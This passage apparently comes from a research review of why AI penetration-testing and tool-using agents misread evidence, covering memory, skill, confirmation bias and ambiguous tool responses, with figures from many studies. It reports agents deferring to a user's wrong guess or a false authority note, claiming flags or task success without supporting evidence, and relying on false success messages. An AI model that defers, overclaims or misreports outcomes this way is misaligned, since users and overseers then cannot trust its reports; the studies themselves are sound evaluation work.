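Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested the memory explanation directly in *Big Enough to Break Out*. They gave two versions of PentestGPT a notebook listing the parts of the target that the agent had already explored. The older version ran on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and a person carried out its commands. The newer version ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on its own.

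The notebook changed no outcomes. The older version was tested with the notebook on only one easy machine, where reasoning time per step nearly tripled, from 99 to 287 seconds. The newer version never repeated an identical search, with or without the notebook, so there was no forgetting for the notebook to prevent. This result is a reason not to add memory by default, but it leaves open whether memory would help on longer tasks.

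Without the notebook, the older version stalled on both harder machines, and the three transcripts contain several misreadings. In one, the agent treated a written description of a flaw as program code it could compile. In another, it found a folder containing a file named after the password, but tried the decoy text inside the file instead. In the third, it mistook a web path it had recovered for a location in the computer's memory, then spent the rest of the run in a debugger. That agent had also repeated earlier analysis as if it had forgotten it, but it finally got stuck because it misread evidence it had just obtained.

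Opus 4.8 solved all three machines in every valid trial, as the skill view predicts, but Lovelace and colleagues changed the model and the harness together. The newer harness accepts only exact excerpts of real output as evidence, which could prevent some errors with any model. The machines also have public solutions that may have been in the training data.

Claude Opus 5, an even newer model, used all 60 of its allowed decisions in all three exploratory runs on a longer target without gaining full control. It kept dividing the same parts of the target into smaller searches and tests, and the final records of two runs contain no attempt at exploitation. It never repeated an identical search, so forgetting is again an unlikely explanation.

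### A hint that helped one model and hurt another

When an agent fails a task, it may seem to lack an ability that it never had a chance to use. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, designed four families of security tasks to distinguish missing abilities from untested ones.

| Task family | What the agent has to do | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed secret reuse | Find a secret and use it later | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 4 of 5 short tasks, 2 of 5 long |
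| Controlled state reuse | See a generated value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, then use the value | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 5 of 15; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 15 of 15 |
| Strategy recovery | Switch to a fallback if the preferred route fails, clearly or ambiguously | Both models together: 30 of 30 |
| Ambiguous-outcome adaptation | Decide what to do after an unclear result | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 8 of 10; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 10 of 10 |

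Each task has checkpoints, which an agent passes only if the evidence appears in its trajectory, so attempting the right action is not enough. One checkpoint marks when the agent first has what it needs to use the ability under test. In controlled state reuse, this is when it sees the value it must use later.

Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 5 of its 15 runs, but poor memory for that value could explain at most one of the ten failures. In the other nine, it never saw the value. Failures in delayed secret reuse could also be mistaken for poor memory. The secret was found in all five long runs, but only two got past an extra search that the short version did not require. Both then used the secret correctly.

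In the trajectories, Flash appeared to fail early in controlled state reuse because it kept trying to log in through SSH, a remote-login service, when it should have been exploring the web services. Shao and colleagues tested this explanation on 92 newly generated copies of the task with eight intermediate actions. Flash attempted each copy three times. In the "rescue" run, after its second command, it received a message explaining which services used the web protocol and which used SSH. In the "placebo" run it received a message of the same length with no useful information, and in the baseline run it received no message.

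Five placebo runs crashed for technical reasons, which left 87 complete pairs. Flash reached the key checkpoint in 83 rescue runs (95.4%) and 57 placebo runs (65.5%). The two runs differed in 32 pairs, of which 29 favoured the hint and 3 the placebo. If the hint had no effect, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be:

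p = 2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960) ÷ 2³² ≈ 0.0000026

The numbers in brackets count the ways 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 32 pairs could go against the majority. The result holds even if all five crashed runs would have reached the checkpoint. Flash did slightly worse with the placebo than with no message, so the benefit is smaller when measured against the baseline, at about 23 points. Once Flash had seen the value, it completed 205 of 210 runs. Flash had lacked a specific piece of knowledge it needed, and one short message largely supplied it.

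Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same tasks, messages and harness. This time the model did worse with the hint, reaching the checkpoint in 72 of 91 rescue runs (79.1%) compared with 90 of 91 placebo runs (98.9%). In 19 of the 20 pairs with different outcomes, only the placebo run reached the checkpoint. If the hint had no effect, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 0.00004.

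The newer model no longer needed help to find the value, as the skill view predicts. But it completed only 36% of the runs in which it saw the value, compared with 98% for the older model. With the placebo, its overall success rate was 44%, compared with 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The experiment does not show why the hint hurt or why Gemini 3.7 Flash failed later in the task. The fixed harness may have contributed, because it capped each reply at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could handicap a model that needs longer replies. A harness that suits one generation of models can evidently suit the next poorly, so developers would have to retest it with each new model.

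### Agents that left an unclear result behind

The fourth task family comes closest to the problem of ambiguous feedback. The agent's preferred route first returns an unclear result. In the "transient" version, a retry meant to verify the result leads to success, while in the "persistent" version the result stays unclear however often the agent retries. Shao and colleagues wanted to compare whether agents in the two versions would verify the result, keep trying or give up.

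The two versions differ only in what happens when an agent returns to the preferred route. In 20 runs across both versions, 18 agents reached the first result, but they generally switched to another route straight away, and none met a second ambiguous result. These runs therefore can't establish whether agents would tell a temporary problem from a lasting one.

All 18 agents went on to complete the task. Switching was reasonable given that goal, because agents with a working alternative did not need to know what had happened on the first route. Because they succeeded without resolving the ambiguity, their success is not evidence that they could have resolved it. The same is true of the perfect score in strategy recovery, where a fallback was always available.

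The unanswered question of whether the first attempt worked would matter more in a penetration test. An agent that moves on may miss a real flaw or, if the attempt worked without the agent noticing, leave changes on the system that nobody knows to undo. A more informative version of the task would remove the alternative route or require the agent to find out whether the first attempt worked.

### Whether newer models will cure the problem

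Most of the support for the idea that misreading can be fixed comes from rising success rates, but an agent can succeed more often without handling evidence better. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced how agents obtained flags in hacking challenges. Execution in the target environment supported only 72.9% of the flags. Human reviewers accepted another 10.9% as valid derivations, and the remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Counting only the flags supported by execution lowered the models' scores by 17.4–22.6%.

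Direct measurements of misreading are scarcer and less consistent. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, a newer model sharply reduced mistaken success criteria in only one of the three systems. The improvement in Anthropic's more recent tests was on general tasks, not on reading the responses of a system under attack. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest models in the security experiments described here, each had problems that better recall would not obviously fix.

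The skill view is most convincing for errors that a knowledgeable reader would not make, such as overlooking a visible password or mistaking a web path for a memory address. Better models should make fewer of these errors, and better tools should help where an agent can't see the full effect of its action. But some responses would be ambiguous even to an expert. In those cases, an agent needs the skill to design another test that would tell the possible explanations apart, and it must also choose to run that test.

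Researchers could measure progress on that ability by giving successive models the same ambiguous responses in the same harness and scoring both what each model concludes and whether it gets in. They would also need to repeat the test with a harness suited to each model, since a fixed harness could make a newer model look worse than it is.

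## The view that agents favour what they already believe

An agent that knows how to resolve an ambiguous response may not try if it thinks it already knows what the response means. Some researchers attribute misreadings to this confirmation bias. An agent with this bias may choose tests that will probably support its hypothesis and skip those that could disprove it. When it reads the results, it may also explain away evidence against the hypothesis or give that evidence too little weight.

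Suppose an agent thinks a web shop lets any logged-in customer open other customers' receipts. It tries a dozen receipts from a logged-in account, and they all open. If the shop actually shows receipts to anyone, with or without a login, none of these requests can reveal it, and the agent will report a smaller flaw than the real one even though it read every response correctly. One request without a login would reveal the larger flaw. A prompt to try the opposite case would help this agent, but it would do little for one that makes the request without a login, sees the receipt open, and decides an old login must still be active.

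### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In a classic 1960 experiment on how people choose tests, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. They learned only whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. They proposed sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both rules and so couldn't show them that their guess was too narrow.

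*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only 6 of the 29 people named the right rule at their first attempt, though 21 found it eventually. Those six averaged 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it. People whose first answer was wrong averaged 0.24.

Preferring tests that fit the current guess isn't always a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that whether these tests can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the real rule. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers that go up by two", the set 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. Such tests can't expose the error when the guess is a special case of the real rule, as it usually was in Wason's experiment.

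### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of this task to eleven model configurations, including three Qwen3 models that were each run with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each of the 80 games began with three numbers that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated a guess and then proposed a test, so the researchers could turn the guess into a short program and check whether the test agreed with it.

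All eleven configurations mostly chose tests that agreed with their guess about the rule, and only about 12–42% of their tests contradicted it. Success rates for finding the rule ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that tested against their guesses more often tended to find it more often.

The researchers tested whether that link was causal by giving the models two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last test and propose a set with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" tells it to find two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement, so a set that breaks one rule is an example of the other. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those averages match the results for the six configurations with reasoning turned on. For the five without it, the published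 results average 19% with no added instruction, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal.

Better choice of tests probably explains only part of the gain. With Think-in-Opposites, the reasoning model QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, while its mix of tests barely changed. That difference is about seven games and could be due to chance. Turning on reasoning also raised success in all three Qwen3 models, while making them less likely to test against their guesses.

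The habit can carry over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then gave it hard mathematics problems, with up to five more tries after a wrong answer. It eventually solved 60% of the 2025 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, while the untrained version solved 33%. Qwen3-32B improved too little to rule out chance.

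Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, object that this work did not track how each guess related to the hidden rule, which determines whether a confirming test is wasted. Their game uses categories instead of numbers. For example, a model might see three obscure vertebrates when the hidden category is animals. Its first guess is usually too narrow, and only an example from outside the guess can correct it. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and used 27% of its tests to confirm its guess. Models without extended reasoning won 33–41% and used 66–82% of their tests that way. Across all 1,200 games, the odds of winning with only confirming tests were about a sixtieth of the odds with none, according to a statistical model that allowed for differences between the players.

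Feedback in both games is only yes or no, so neither shows how models interpret evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this using rules that hold by default until an exception overturns them. It found a statistically significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Qwen3-32B showed almost no bias when it reasoned step by step. But in the number game, turning on reasoning cut the same model's share of tests against its own guess from about 33% to 12%, so a model may interpret contrary evidence fairly and still rarely look for it.

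### A wrong guess planted before a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied how agents look for evidence and read it. They invented 200 small worlds, each with a question such as who wrote a set of tables. In each world, three short documents named the right person and three named the wrong one. The agent could make up to eight calls to search the collection or open a document. In one condition, it received only the question. In another, the user also said they thought the answer was the person named in the incorrect documents, but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

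The table shows how much the wrong guess reduced three measures: accuracy, how often the agent's searches returned evidence against the guess, and how often the agent opened that evidence. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative figure is an increase.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding contrary evidence | Drop in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
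| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Luna and Sol mostly stopped finding the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but didn't open it. GLM-5 opened it about as often as before and still got more answers wrong. In the runs where GLM-5 opened contrary evidence, the share ending with the planted answer rose from 1% to 25%. The three Claude models at the bottom of the table showed no detectable harm. Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

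Luna may be less biased than its results suggest. The wrong person's name appeared in 79% of its searches after the user's guess, up from 14%. The search tool matches words, so a search for that name brings up documents that mention it. Luna may have been looking for support for the guess or only reusing the user's words.

Xiao and Yu told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering, with mixed results. Sol's accuracy rose by 40 points and Luna's by 30, as both found and opened more of the contrary documents. GLM-5 also gained about 30 points, though it opened such documents hardly more often than before. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, so an agent that misreads evidence can evidently see more of it without benefiting.

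Xiao and Yu caution that agents may have followed the wrong guess because they trusted the user or wanted to agree. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found similar deference in models that judge other agents' work. A single false note from an apparent authority overturned up to 40% of the models' correct verdicts. When agents in Xiao and Yu's experiment had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effect on accuracy ranged from a 6-point loss to a 9.5-point gain, and only GLM-5's gain was statistically detectable. This weakens the case for bias in penetration testing, where the agent usually forms the hypothesis itself. But the agents in the experiment were guessing about fictional people and had no reason to take their guesses seriously, whereas a testing agent may have spent an hour on its hypothesis.

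Another of their experiments comes closer to that situation. Agents began with a record of either ten unproductive searches or the same number of neutral ones. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive strategy in 87% of runs after the neutral record and in 23.5% after the unproductive one. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the unproductive record, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. Whether the record described the work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference. The agents thus seem to have continued the approach in the record regardless of who had started it.

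### Which claims a model chooses to check

A security agent often works from another program's output and has to decide which parts to trust. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this choice in models that audit source code. The models read vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ functions, along with notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were false, either describing a safety check that the vulnerable version lacked (a false assurance) or reporting as missing a check that the repaired version had (a false alarm). The models could refute either kind by reading the code. Liu and Gao compared the models' verdicts after false notes with their verdicts after true notes about the same operations.

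False assurances did more harm than false alarms, reducing the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat caught from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because they prompted it to look for the check, which it then found. The model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

Accuracy alone can hide this difference, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to be misled by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

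asymmetry = shift towards "safe" under false assurances − shift towards "vulnerable" under false alarms

For deepseek-chat this is roughly 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23, assuming every answer contained a verdict. Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24, and six of the seven showed it.

False assurances might simply be harder to refute than false alarms, since the auditor has to establish that something is absent. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat, in a separate call, to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually check the claims but often didn't during the audit. False assurances were still somewhat harder to refute. Among the 57 pairs of functions with both kinds of false note, the model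 refuted every false alarm in 48 of the repaired versions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

Making that separate check routine, and showing the auditor which claims had failed it, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Instructions within the audit itself improved accuracy less reliably. Presenting assurances as claims still to be verified raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to choose that wording, but by 7 points on others, which was not statistically significant.

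The models chose their tests selectively, as one would expect from confirmation bias, but it is less clear that they were protecting a belief. Liu and Gao looked for signs that models follow notes that agree with their existing leaning, but dropped the idea because meaningless changes to the prompt flipped verdicts about as often as the notes did. They suggest that telling a model a check is missing prompts it to search, while telling it the check is present gives it a reason to stop looking. Models may also tend to agree with statements that reduce their work, or warnings may stand out because the prompt is about security.

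### An empty result with three explanations

The same choice of what to check can lead an agent to blame the wrong cause for a failure. Suppose an agent sends a request that should make a search page return records it ought to withhold, and gets an empty list. Before it saw the result, it gave a 50% chance that there was no flaw to exploit, 30% that its request was malformed and 20% that its login session had expired. The empty list has a probability of 95% if there is no flaw and 90% under each of the other explanations. By Bayes' rule:

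P(expired | empty) = 0.20 × 0.90 ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 19.5%

The result has told the agent almost nothing. A control can do better. In the same session, the agent asks for a page that any logged-in user can see, such as its own account page. This request always fails if the session has expired, and otherwise fails 5% of the time. If it fails:

P(expired | control fails) = 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.805 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

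| Explanation | At the start | After the empty list | If the control then fails | If the control succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 50% | 51.4% | 10.9% | 63.8% |
| Malformed request | 30% | 29.2% | 6.2% | 36.2% |
| Expired session | 20% | 19.5% | 82.9% | 0% |

After the control fails, the agent should log in again and repeat its original request. The expired session probably explains the empty list, so the agent still doesn't know whether the flaw exists.

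An agent committed to "no flaw" has little reason to run the control, because its own account page has nothing to do with the search page. It might instead send four more versions of the exploit, get four more empty lists, and report that the target is safe. Even if all five results were independent, they would raise the probability of "no flaw" from 50% to only about 57%. The increase is probably smaller, because an expired session would make every version fail in the same way. If the session had expired, the agent would have blamed the wrong cause for its failure and might have missed a real flaw.

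Defensive agents also treat empty results as more informative than they are. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs for an agent that decides whether a security alert needs a human's attention. When the agent's searches for related activity found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that came from real attacks.

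The agents may have dismissed those alerts for reasons other than bias. About 82% of the alerts in the test were harmless, so an agent that started from that rate and learned nothing more about an alert would still think it was probably harmless. Its mistake would be to close the alert on so little evidence. The agents also sometimes changed their first answers. One design that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. Another, which asked itself checking questions, corrected 25 errors and introduced 132.

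### Telling bias from forgetting, ignorance and a reasonable prior

If an agent skips the control because it has forgotten that sessions expire after ten minutes, reminding it should fix the error. If it skips the control because it doesn't know that sessions expire, it should also be unable to explain the empty list when asked. Bias is a more likely explanation when the agent has the evidence available and can make the check, but doesn't do so unless asked. Liu and Gao came close to showing this with their separate call. Xiao and Yu's results with dead-end records are also evidence against forgetting, because a neutral record of the same length did much less harm.

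A reasonable prior is harder to rule out. In the earlier example of a server error, an agent that initially gave success a 5% chance was right to remain doubtful after an error that doubled the odds. Two agents with different starting beliefs can even move further apart after seeing the same evidence while both follow Bayes' rule. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) shows this mathematically and concludes that some of what psychologists have called biased interpretation is not irrational. However, such beliefs should converge on average if the agents keep seeing the same kind of evidence.

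A single run therefore cannot show whether an agent favours what it already believes, but many runs might. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the property that a Bayesian reasoner's current belief equals the belief it expects, on average, to hold after a test. In the worked example, the control has a 23.5% chance of failing, which would raise the belief in "expired session" to 82.9%, and a 76.5% chance of succeeding, which would lower it to zero. The weighted average is 19.5%, the same as the starting belief. If an agent's beliefs reliably move further in the direction it already leans, it is favouring those beliefs regardless of the evidence.

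By that measure, models do not always favour their existing beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied it to models that chose experiments, after finding that extra background information helped them little. The models might have held too firmly to that information or overreacted to new data, and the pattern of their beliefs ruled out the first explanation. However, the measure is limited because the averages balance only if the agent's probabilities match how often things happen. An overconfident agent will tend to become less sure of its first belief as results come in, which could hide a bias in how it reads them.

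A researcher could test this view directly in security by giving agents the same target and the same empty result, but starting some with the explanation "no flaw" and others with "expired session". The researcher would tell both groups the same starting odds, make the control available, and count how often each group ran it. None of the studies described here did this on a live target.

Very little of the evidence for bias comes from penetration testing. The number games, the category game and the fictional worlds did not involve security. Liu and Gao's models read security-relevant code but never sent a request, and Tsegai and colleagues studied defenders. Anthropic found biased reasoning in Claude models that entered real systems during tests, but the rest of the direct evidence is mostly repeated mistakes, which could have several causes. Yu and colleagues found such repetition in two-thirds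 of failed runs but attributed it to lost context.

Lovelace and colleagues looked for fixation itself, which they define as varying a failed tactic without changing the broader approach. They found it in all three stalled runs of the older PentestGPT. In one, the agent spent about six rounds on variations of one way to gain higher privileges, and in another it spent about ten rounds guessing passwords. The third run also showed the signs of forgetting described earlier, so it is hard to separate fixation from forgetting in that run.

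## The view that the fault lies in unclear tools

Some researchers look for the fault in the tools, because a tool may return the same message for two different outcomes. An agent can then misread the message even if it has a perfect memory and is willing to drop its first guess.

Suppose an agent has to add a customer to a company's database, and the request times out. Resending the request creates a duplicate if the server already created the record, but moving on leaves the customer out of the database if the request never arrived.

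Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, turns this into a general argument. Write O(h) for what the agent observes after a history h, and Safe(h) for the set of next actions that would then be safe. The agent faces what Wang calls operational ambiguity when two histories satisfy:

O(h₁) = O(h₂) and Safe(h₁) ∩ Safe(h₂) = ∅

After this kind of timeout, the agent can't tell whether its request created the customer record. Resending could create a duplicate, and not resending could leave the customer missing. Better reasoning can improve the agent's estimate of which is more likely, but it can't guarantee the right choice. If the record already exists after 40% of such timeouts, and a duplicate is as bad as a missing customer, the best policy is to resend every time, even though this creates a duplicate in 40% of cases.

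A better tool can remove the ambiguity in two ways. It can show the agent something that differs between the histories, such as the status of the original request, or it can make one action safe in both, for example by recognising a repeated request and ignoring it. But if the agent can already search the database reliably, searching is safe in both histories and the second condition fails. In that case, resending without searching is the agent's own mistake.

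### Responses that don't match what happened

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool atomic if its response faithfully reports how the action changed the system. It lists four common ways tools fail to do this, shown here with the customer record.

| Fault | What happens to the record | How the agent can go wrong |
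|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server creates it, but the reply never arrives | Creates a duplicate |
| Delayed visibility | The server creates it, but a search reaches a copy of the database that has not caught up (a stale read) | Concludes that the record is missing |
| Partial success | The server creates it but leaves out the customer's status | Finds the record and assumes the job is done |
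| Conflict | Another user changes it after the agent last read it, so the agent's update fails | Resends an update that no longer fits |

Delayed visibility is awkward for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by checking, because the check itself can return the wrong answer.

A tool can also report success when it has done nothing. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) had agents try to change airline reservations in a simulation, but blocked the change and let the tool return its usual success message. The agents could reread the reservation with an ordinary tool. They did so before first using the result in 57 of 141 runs, and in 17 of those they still treated the change as made. In the other 84 runs, they always relied on the false message.

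The interface affected how often agents checked the reservation. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read it back, agents did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false message in all 115, up from 76. But the choice of model mattered at least as much. With the same tool, GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false message once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it in 30 runs and relied on the message every time. A good reasoner could have avoided most of these errors by making one call to get the evidence.

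Agents notice a failure much more often when it comes with an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced single faults into multi-step tasks for six models. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% probably includes some false alarms. *When Tools Fail* (2026) found a similar gap in recovery rates, which were 37.15% lower when the fault produced no explicit error.

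In Kraishan's tests, versions of the models that reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. Telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check whether each result was what they expected did not improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

It is less clear how often real tools mislead agents in this way. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 cases in 15 scientific tools where a call seemed to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading information without a warning. They traced 52 to the databases' interfaces for other programs, 25 to the software that connects those interfaces to the agent, and only a few to the agent itself. However, they chose their test cases by looking for gaps and conflicts in the tools' documentation and code, which favours finding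 faults in the tools.

### Checking before a retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, that checks what happened before it repeats an action. For the customer record, it works like this:

1. The wrapper sends the request with a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. A server that supports such keys recognises a repeat and does not carry it out twice.
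2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, the wrapper passes it on and stops.
3. If the response is uncertain, as with a timeout, the wrapper waits and then checks the postcondition. It reads the database without changing anything and looks for a record with the right contents, since a half-finished record would pass a test for mere existence.
4. If the postcondition holds, the wrapper reports success and does not resend. If it clearly doesn't hold, the wrapper resends with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper tries again until it reaches its limit.

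A clear success message ends the procedure at step 2, so the wrapper does not protect against a tool that falsely reports success. The published procedure also returns "failure" if it reaches its limit while the check is still inconclusive. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps "unknown" as a separate outcome and also allows the case to be handed over. In a security report, that would distinguish a flaw the agent could not confirm from one that does not exist.

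In August 2026, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues reported a test of the wrapper with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and simulated tools. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, mark it active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The researchers ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs. At the high level, the chances were 35% for a timeout after dispatch, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict.

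| Task | Fault level | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without wrapper | Runs with duplicates, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

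Duplicates fell in all six comparisons. The researchers call all six reductions significant, but the p-values for the customer task at the low and medium levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the unwrapped agent was told to retry failed calls without checking the state and to leave out the keys. The experiment shows that checking beats blind retrying, but an unwrapped agent left to its own judgement might have done better.

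A separate run on the customer task tested how much of the gain came from checking and how much from retrying. Agents that retried without checking succeeded about 58% of the time, agents that checked but never retried about 80%, and agents with the full procedure about 72%. Checking seems to account for the gain, and a new fault can occur during a retry.

The table shows that, with the wrapper, the agent succeeded in every high-fault run of the customer task but duplicated an action in 20% of them, even though the task called for exactly one message. This may be because the published postcondition covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so checking it would not reveal a duplicate message.

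### The same task with a different interface

Wang ran a broader set of experiments on the same idea, giving agents the same task, starting state and injected fault with two interfaces that differed in one feature. To test whether agents could correctly say what they had achieved, Wang had the tool report success when the required state did not hold, or failure when it did. Only one interface let the agent check that state against an authoritative record.

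The checks improved the correctness of final claims by 0.278 across 144 matched pairs (95% confidence interval 0.181 to 0.375), a net gain in 40 pairs. In a secondary test, the tool overstated the result of an action with several parts that was only partly complete. The checks improved correctness there by 0.519 across 27 pairs, a net gain in 14. The interval is wider, from 0.259 to 0.778, because the sample is smaller.

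The main gain came entirely from two of the three models. It was 0.479 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.354 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the run records, GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence from the checks and could use it. But it already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid the false claims the test was designed to catch, so the checks had nothing to correct. Wang concludes that a careful model can partly substitute for a check. It can't fully replace one, because an agent that declines to confirm an outcome avoids a false claim but still doesn't know whether the record exists.

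Among Wang's other comparisons, the one on lost replies is closest to the customer example. When the server carried out an action but its reply was lost, a better interface cut duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points across 72 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol again benefited less than the other two models. In a smaller repeat with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and the better ones to none. Some of the larger effects are less informative. Letting agents resume an interrupted request raised recovery by 100 points for every model, but agents without that feature never recovered, so a model's skill had little room to matter. Wang also deliberately chose tasks that trigger each fault, so the results don't show how common the faults are.

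The newest models may need less help when they can inspect the system themselves. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, had agents create issues and write reports in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The injected faults included losing the reply after GitLab had saved a change. When given information about what had run and advice on the next step, the older GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, up from 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gained nothing, because they already completed every recoverable case with a known outcome. All three models ran with software that handled some of the recovery automatically. Gupta did not test them without it, so the software may explain some of their success.

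More explicit messages can also do harm. In Gupta's main comparison, an earlier version of the advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate from 65.7% to 57.4%. This advice listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. In 20 cases, the agent failed with this advice but succeeded with a neutral reminder. In each case, it hit a temporary rate limit and reported the task as incomplete without calling another tool.

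### When repeating a query helps

An agent might also test a doubtful response by asking again. The June 2026 study *Don't Blindly Trust It* examined this in question answering, where agents searched a small collection of encyclopedia pages. The researchers kept the prompt and available actions the same but varied whether the search returned the right pages, the wrong ones or nothing. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with the right pages, 22.3 with nothing and 4.7 with the wrong pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 under the same conditions. It mattered whether the fault persisted, since Qwen still scored 39.1 when only the first search went wrong.

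The researchers then added an automatic check that ran every query twice. If the two results had enough words in common, the agent saw one of them. Otherwise it saw a message saying the search had found nothing. They tested the check with 30%, 50% and 70% of results corrupted.

| Model | Score with no search results | Change at 30% | Change at 50% | Change at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
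| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The second column may explain why the check helped one model and hurt the other. After the check rejects a result, the agent has to rely on its own knowledge. Qwen could answer some of the questions this way, but Llama could answer hardly any. The researchers looked for the same pattern within Qwen's results by comparing the questions it could answer unaided with those it couldn't. The differences were generally in the expected direction but did not consistently meet the statistical threshold set in advance.

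The check also threw away good evidence. It accepted no corrupted results in Qwen's runs, but a result could pass only if both copies were sound. If each copy has an independent chance c of being corrupted, then:

share accepted = (1 − c)²

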